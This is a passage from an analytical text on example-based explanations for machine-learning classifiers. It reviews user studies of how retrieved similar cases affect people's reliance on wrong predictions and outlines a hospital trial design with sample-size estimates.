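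For each new beat, the display retrieved the 50 nearest training cases in the network's last hidden layer. A bar chart showed how many belonged to each class, and a row of 50 coloured dots showed them in order of similarity. Users could select any stretch of dots to overlay those heartbeats, so similar beats merged into one line and dissimilar ones formed a tangle. The designers considered showing distances but left them out because distances in the embedding would be meaningless to doctors and the dots would have overlapped.

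The participants were 11 physicians and three fourth-year medical students. Each used the neighbour display and a comparison display, in random order. The comparison display showed the predicted class, its probability and the heartbeat. It also highlighted the beat's most important segments using LIME, a program that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Everyone then used the neighbour display again with an editor that could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and show how the neighbours changed. Each condition had 12 beats, three from each class, and the prediction was wrong for four of them. Participants thought aloud and said whether they agreed with each prediction.

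| Mean agreement (standard deviation) | Highlighting | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| With correct predictions | 0.64 (0.20) | 0.70 (0.16) | 0.67 (0.12) |
| With wrong predictions | 0.73 (0.23) | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.50 (0.24) |

With highlighting, participants accepted wrong predictions slightly more often than correct ones. With neighbours, they accepted correct predictions 22 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The editor barely changed either rate.

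The recordings suggest why. In the highlighting condition, seven participants began to name the right class and then talked themselves into the model's wrong answer. One started to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found features that could pass for normal. When participants saw neighbours, they could check the prediction against them. In one case, most of the retrieved beats were normal, but a participant noticed that the normal beats had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, and the new beat did not. The supraventricular beats among the neighbours also lacked a P-wave, and the participant correctly chose that class.

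#### How far to trust the numbers

Each rate covers 14 people judging four wrong predictions, so the two rates correspond to about 41 and 27 acceptances out of 56. Suresh and colleagues give no significance test. If a person's rates in the two conditions are uncorrelated, the 95 per cent interval for the 25-point difference runs from about 5 to 45 points. The 6-point difference for correct predictions could easily be due to chance.

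The standard deviations are large mostly because each person's rate is based on only four predictions. Even if every participant had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong prediction, their individual rates would have a standard deviation of 0.25. The small number of beats is a more serious limit. The researchers chose the beats for each condition in advance, so the result depends on a few wrong predictions that may have been unusually easy or hard to spot.

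The predictions also came from different rules, with the highlighting condition using the network's most probable class and the neighbour condition using the majority class among the 50 neighbours. The majority rule answers Dodge's objection about soundness, because the display listed the cases that determined the prediction. But it means that wrong predictions in the two conditions were different kinds of error. A wrong majority vote may be visibly split, which gives users a reason to doubt it.

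The study had no condition that showed the prediction alone, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.48 could mean that neighbours make people less likely to accept wrong predictions, that highlighting makes them more likely to, or both. "Did not agree" also covered uncertainty as well as disagreement. Participants often wanted more information about the patient before deciding, so 0.48 does not mean that they corrected the other 52 per cent.

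Agreement with correct predictions was low everywhere. In a typical sample of 1,000 heartbeats, this network would classify about 983 correctly. Doctors who accepted only 70 per cent of those would query about 295 correct predictions along with nine wrong ones. The real number of queries would probably be much smaller, because nearly nine in ten heartbeats are normal, whereas the study drew equally from all four classes.

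#### Nobody thought of the training data

Every beat came from the same collection as the training data, so the study did not test distribution shift. It did include some beats that the training data covered sparsely. When the neighbours of a rare beat looked nothing like it, participants were puzzled about why the model treated them as similar. It did not occur to them that the training data might contain too few beats of that kind, although they understood the idea at once when the researchers explained it afterwards.

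So the display made doctors more cautious without showing them why. That may be enough for a single decision, because a doctor who distrusts the neighbours will look for other evidence, but it isn't enough if we hope users will report gaps in the training data. Suresh and colleagues recommend telling users how the training data are distributed and what that implies. The sentence that accompanies the neighbour count would give users this information as they make the decision.

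### Examples that always support the advice

An experiment with a different kind of example suggests the opposite. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual before a meal. An invented system gave advice based on factors such as sleep, temperature and planned exercise. Participants saw an example-based explanation, a rule, or no explanation.

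The system's rules were slightly wrong on purpose. For instance, the correct rule called for a lower dose with more than 17 minutes of planned exercise, but the system applied it only above 20 minutes. Over 18 practice rounds, participants learned from feedback that the advice could be wrong. They then made 30 decisions, and the advice was right for two-thirds of them.

People who saw examples followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.001). Rules had a weaker effect in the same direction (p = 0.049), and the difference between examples and rules was not significant (p = 0.068). The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups.

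This is the result that Dodge cites against case-based explanation. But van der Waa and colleagues counted every time a participant followed the advice, whether it was right or wrong, so the published figures do not show how much of the increase was harmful. The formula for final accuracy gives a partial answer. If advice is right two-thirds of the time, following it more often at random raises accuracy by a third of the increase in agreement, so 15 extra points of agreement would bring 5 extra points of accuracy. People who saw examples did make slightly more correct decisions, though not significantly, which is the pattern that would result if examples made people follow advice more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

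The examples had little chance of producing a better result, because they supported the advice even when it was wrong. The researchers wrote two examples for each explanation. One described a similar past situation in which the same advice had proved right, and the other described a different situation in which the opposite advice had proved right. A participant on a cold day might read that the same advice had worked the day before, when it was one degree colder. A real search near the faulty exercise threshold could have found days with 18 or 19 minutes of exercise on which the advice had failed.

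A persuasive explanation may lead people to trust wrong advice, a danger that *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) calls the "white box paradox".

### Cases that can contradict the model

#### Leaves

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, used examples that could count against a prediction. Thirty-three employees of a US national laboratory played assistant botanists. A classifier with 71 per cent accuracy suggested which of ten species a leaf belonged to, and the participants chose whether to follow each suggestion. After each decision, they learned whether the classifier had been right.

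The program went through the training cases most like the new leaf, in order of similarity, until it reached leaves of other species. Participants therefore saw the closest leaves of the suggested species together with similar-looking leaves of other species. The researchers tried three layouts, and showed each leaf either as a photograph or as a circular chart of its 14 measurements.

They recorded how often people followed wrong suggestions, which they called overtrust, and how often people rejected correct ones, which they called undertrust. Both measure reliance, despite their names. People followed wrong suggestions less often with the examples than with no explanation, by about one standard deviation. With photographs, they also rejected correct suggestions less often, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the effect of the charts on this was unclear. The layout mattered much less than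 whether the examples were photographs or charts.

Photographs probably did well because people could compare leaves by eye. Few of them could name a leaf unaided, but labelled pictures of the main candidates let them do some of the classifying themselves. The retrieved cases then work like a page from a field guide, and are useful even to people who don't think about how the classifier works. The constant feedback may also have helped, and few loan officers would get similar feedback.

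#### Incomes and professions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) gives enough detail to show when retrieved cases help and when they do harm. Half of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Each participant first made 16 decisions alone. They then saw the same 16 items again with the model's prediction, eight with feature weights or highlighted words from LIME and eight with the two nearest training cases. The display showed each retrieved case's true answer and the model's prediction for it.

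| Share of correct decisions | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone, on these items | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with feature explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with two similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People who saw similar cases were more accurate than the model and more accurate than they had been unaided, although the improvement over working alone was significant only for profession (p = 0.04) and marginal for income (p = 0.07). They must have done more than copy the true answer of the nearest case, which would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. The order of the two explanation styles was random, but the unaided round always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement over working alone.

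The two explanation styles differed most when the model was wrong. Across both tasks, participants with feature explanations answered 31 of 78 such items correctly on their own, but only 16 after seeing the prediction. With similar cases, the number fell only from 38 to 34. This small overall drop combines large increases and decreases, which appear when the published counts are sorted by how the model had done on the two retrieved cases.

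| The model's prediction for the new item | Its errors on the two retrieved cases | Decisions | Correct when alone | Correct with the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Two | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong | One | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | None | 33 | 13 | 9 |
| Right | Two | 0 | – | – |
| Right | One | 37 | 22 | 27 |
| Right | None | 93 | 66 | 87 |

Two visible errors were a clear warning, and most participants acted on it. No correct prediction came with two visible errors, though a larger sample of items would surely include some that did. For the other 55 wrong predictions, participants made 23 correct decisions alone but only 14 with the display. Similar cases that the model had got right wrongly reassured them.

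A builder who wants to use this warning needs to check that it can occur. A model that fits its training cases perfectly, like the random forests described earlier, makes no errors on the retrieved cases, so the warning would never appear. The builder can fix this by showing predictions for those cases from versions of the model that were not trained on them.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Eleven preferred feature explanations, but seven of them made better decisions with similar cases. Ten preferred similar cases, and five had no preference.

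### Why the results conflict

| Study | Participants and task | Cases shown | Could they count against the prediction? | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | 14 physicians and students, heartbeats | 50 nearest, with labels | Yes | Less than with highlighting |
| Yang and colleagues | 33 laboratory staff, leaves | Nearest of the suggested and rival species | Yes | Less than with no explanation |
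| Chen and colleagues | 26 people, mostly experienced with machine learning, incomes or professions | 2 nearest, with true answers and predictions | Yes | Less than with feature explanations |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | 45 people without diabetes, insulin doses | 2 written by the researchers | No | Not separated, but they followed all advice more than with no explanation |

The most likely explanation for the difference is whether the similar cases could count against the prediction. In the insulin study, the similar example always supported the advice. Chen and colleagues point to a related design in an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, where the examples came only from cases the model had predicted correctly. That experiment found no advantage for examples over feature explanations. Examples chosen this way can't warn users by showing them similar cases that the model got wrong.

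Two of the favourable studies compared similar cases against feature explanations, which Chen and colleagues found made people worse at rejecting wrong predictions than they were alone. Similar cases may therefore look protective partly because feature explanations do harm. The leaf study avoids this problem because it compared similar cases against giving no explanation.

Expertise seems less important than one might expect. Physicians used medical knowledge to reject misleading neighbours, but the laboratory staff improved without knowing much botany. Chen and colleagues report that the five participants who did worst alone rose from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent with similar cases. Selecting the five lowest scorers would produce some of that rise by itself, since a few of them had been unlucky. The person's ability to compare the cases with the new input may matter more than expertise. This comparison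 is easy with a photograph or a waveform and harder with a chart of 14 measurements.

None of the four displays gave the distance to the retrieved cases as a number, or a count of cases within a radius, so they did not test how well similar cases can reveal sparse coverage. When the displays helped, they did so mainly by revealing disagreement, through mixed labels or visible errors. Sparse coverage may produce neither. For example, the applicant on £55,000 has three distant neighbours, and a lender's model could have predicted all three correctly.

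Suresh and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues in which specific examples helped physicians understand a model's results on medical images. This clinical evidence on retrieved images is also limited, because a physician can understand a result and still rely on it when it is wrong.

### When the inputs have shifted

Two experiments from 2021 did test people on inputs unlike the training data. Neither showed them retrieved cases.

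In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, Liu, Lai and Tan gave people in-distribution and out-of-distribution items in three prediction tasks. With in-distribution items, people assisted by the model tended to do worse than the model alone. The gap was smaller with out-of-distribution items, where the model was less accurate. The explanations highlighted features, and an interactive version let people change the input and see how the prediction changed. People found the interactive version more useful, but it did little to improve their decisions.

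Chiang and Yin, in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution inputs than for familiar ones, the reverse of what they should do. This may be because people are also less sure of their own judgement when a case is unfamiliar. Warning them that the model might perform differently on different data reduced this overreliance. Letting them see charts of the data distributions and the model's performance did not seem to help.

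Together with the heartbeat study, these results support stating the conclusion in words. The physicians did not work out on their own that odd neighbours meant too little training data. Chiang and Yin's participants became more careful when given a plain warning, but not when shown charts of the data. These experiments did not test whether a warning about one input would work better than a general one, or what effect adding the retrieved cases to the warning would have.

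Retrieved cases could do harm under concept shift, because neighbours that support an outdated answer would give users the same false reassurance that misled participants in Chen and colleagues' study.

### A test for a deployed display

Developers can answer these questions for their own system using past cases with known outcomes. For example, the hospital from the coverage example has 106 scans of children in its training data. Its developers want to know whether showing doctors similar scans helps them rely on the right predictions.

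#### Making a sparse subset

The developers remove 100 of the children's scans, retrain the model on the rest, and use those 100 as test cases. These scans are certainly unfamiliar to the retrained model, and their correct diagnoses are on file. The developers should check that the neighbour counts have dropped, because feature collapse could hide the gap. They take familiar test cases from held-out scans of adults. They must never use the weakened model on a current patient.

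Each doctor reads 60 scans, 30 familiar and 30 unfamiliar, with 12 wrong predictions in each half. A working system should make far fewer errors, but at a realistic error rate each doctor would need to read hundreds of scans to see this many errors. A few of the wrong predictions on familiar scans should have close neighbours that all support them. These cases imitate concept shift and help measure how much harm a reassuring display can do.

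#### Conditions

The developers assign each doctor at random to one of four displays:

- the prediction alone
- the prediction with the ten nearest training scans and their diagnoses
- the same ten scans, with the neighbour count, the distance rank and a sentence such as "The training data contain very few scans like this one. Ask a colleague to check it."
- the prediction with the count, rank and sentence but no scans

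The sentence changes with the count, so familiar scans get a neutral version. All four groups see the same predictions from the same model, which avoids the main ambiguity of the heartbeat study. Children's scans may be harder for doctors to read whatever the model does, but this affects every group equally. If the third display does better than the second, doctors needed the words. If the fourth does as well as the third, the hospital can avoid the privacy problems of showing other patients' scans.

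#### Measures

For every scan, the doctor accepts the prediction, rejects it or refers the scan to a colleague. The developers report how often each happens for the four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar scan and correct or wrong prediction. The main result is how often doctors accept wrong predictions on unfamiliar scans. The developers also check how often doctors accept correct predictions on familiar scans, because a useful display should hardly change that rate.

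Knowing what the doctor would have decided alone helps distinguish a doctor who kept a correct diagnosis from one who abandoned it. Chen and colleagues note that people asked for their own decision immediately before seeing the prediction may be less willing to change their minds, because they have just committed themselves. Asking in a separate session some weeks earlier, with the scans in a different order, reduces this problem.

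At the end of the test, the developers can ask users which kinds of patient the training data cover poorly. Nobody in the heartbeat study would have answered correctly.

Questionnaires are worth including, but they can't replace measuring users' decisions. In *PaperTrail*, which showed sources instead of training cases, trust fell without a measurable change in reliance, though a study of 26 people could easily miss a modest change. In the insulin study, people's ratings of how well they could tell good advice from bad were barely correlated (0.15) with how many correct decisions they made.

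#### How many doctors

A common rule gives the number of people needed in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 0.05 threshold:

n ≈ 16 σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in agreement worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of agreement across people. The heartbeat study suggests a σ of about 0.25 when each person sees four wrong predictions. A study would then need 16 doctors per group to detect a difference of 25 percentage points, about 45 to detect 15 points, and 100 to detect 10 points.

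Showing each doctor more wrong predictions is often easier than finding more doctors. With 12 wrong predictions on unfamiliar scans, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.14. Allowing another 0.10 for real differences between doctors brings σ to about 0.18. Detecting a 15-point difference then requires about 22 doctors per group instead of 45.

The developers will also want to know whether the display reduces agreement with wrong predictions more on unfamiliar scans than on familiar ones. Because this test compares two differences, each with its own chance variation, it needs about 30 doctors per group to detect an extra 15-point reduction. Testing all four displays would therefore take 120 doctors, more than most hospitals can spare. A smaller trial could start with the second and third displays and would need only 60.

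If every doctor judges the same 12 wrong predictions, the result may depend on peculiarities of those 12 scans, however many doctors take part. Each doctor should therefore get a different selection from the pool of 100.

#### From test results to ordinary use

The test contains a far higher share of errors and unfamiliar scans than the hospital normally sees, so its overall accuracy doesn't predict accuracy there. The developers should apply the four separate rates to the normal mix of patients. Suppose 1,000 ordinary scans include 50 unfamiliar ones, of which the model gets 15 wrong, and 950 familiar ones, of which it gets 38 wrong. The table uses invented test results and, for simplicity, assumes that the display does not change how often users agree with wrong predictions on familiar scans.

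| Predictions per 1,000 scans | Agreement without the display | Agreement with it | Extra predictions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 wrong, unfamiliar | 80% | 50% | 4.5 |
| 35 correct, unfamiliar | 90% | 60% | 10.5 |
| 38 wrong, familiar | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 912 correct, familiar | 95% | 93% | 18.2 |

Doctors would question about 33 more predictions, of which four or five would be wrong. The extra checking may be justified if a missed diagnosis is dangerous and a second reading takes five minutes. More than half of the extra work comes from the 2-point drop on familiar scans, so the developers should first look for wording that causes less doubt where the data are plentiful.

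Doctors may also behave differently once they are used to the display. The hospital can introduce it in one department at a time, in random order, and keep recording acceptances, rejections and referrals. At 1,000 scans a week, the model would make about 15 wrong predictions on unfamiliar scans each week across all departments, so collecting 120 would take about two months.
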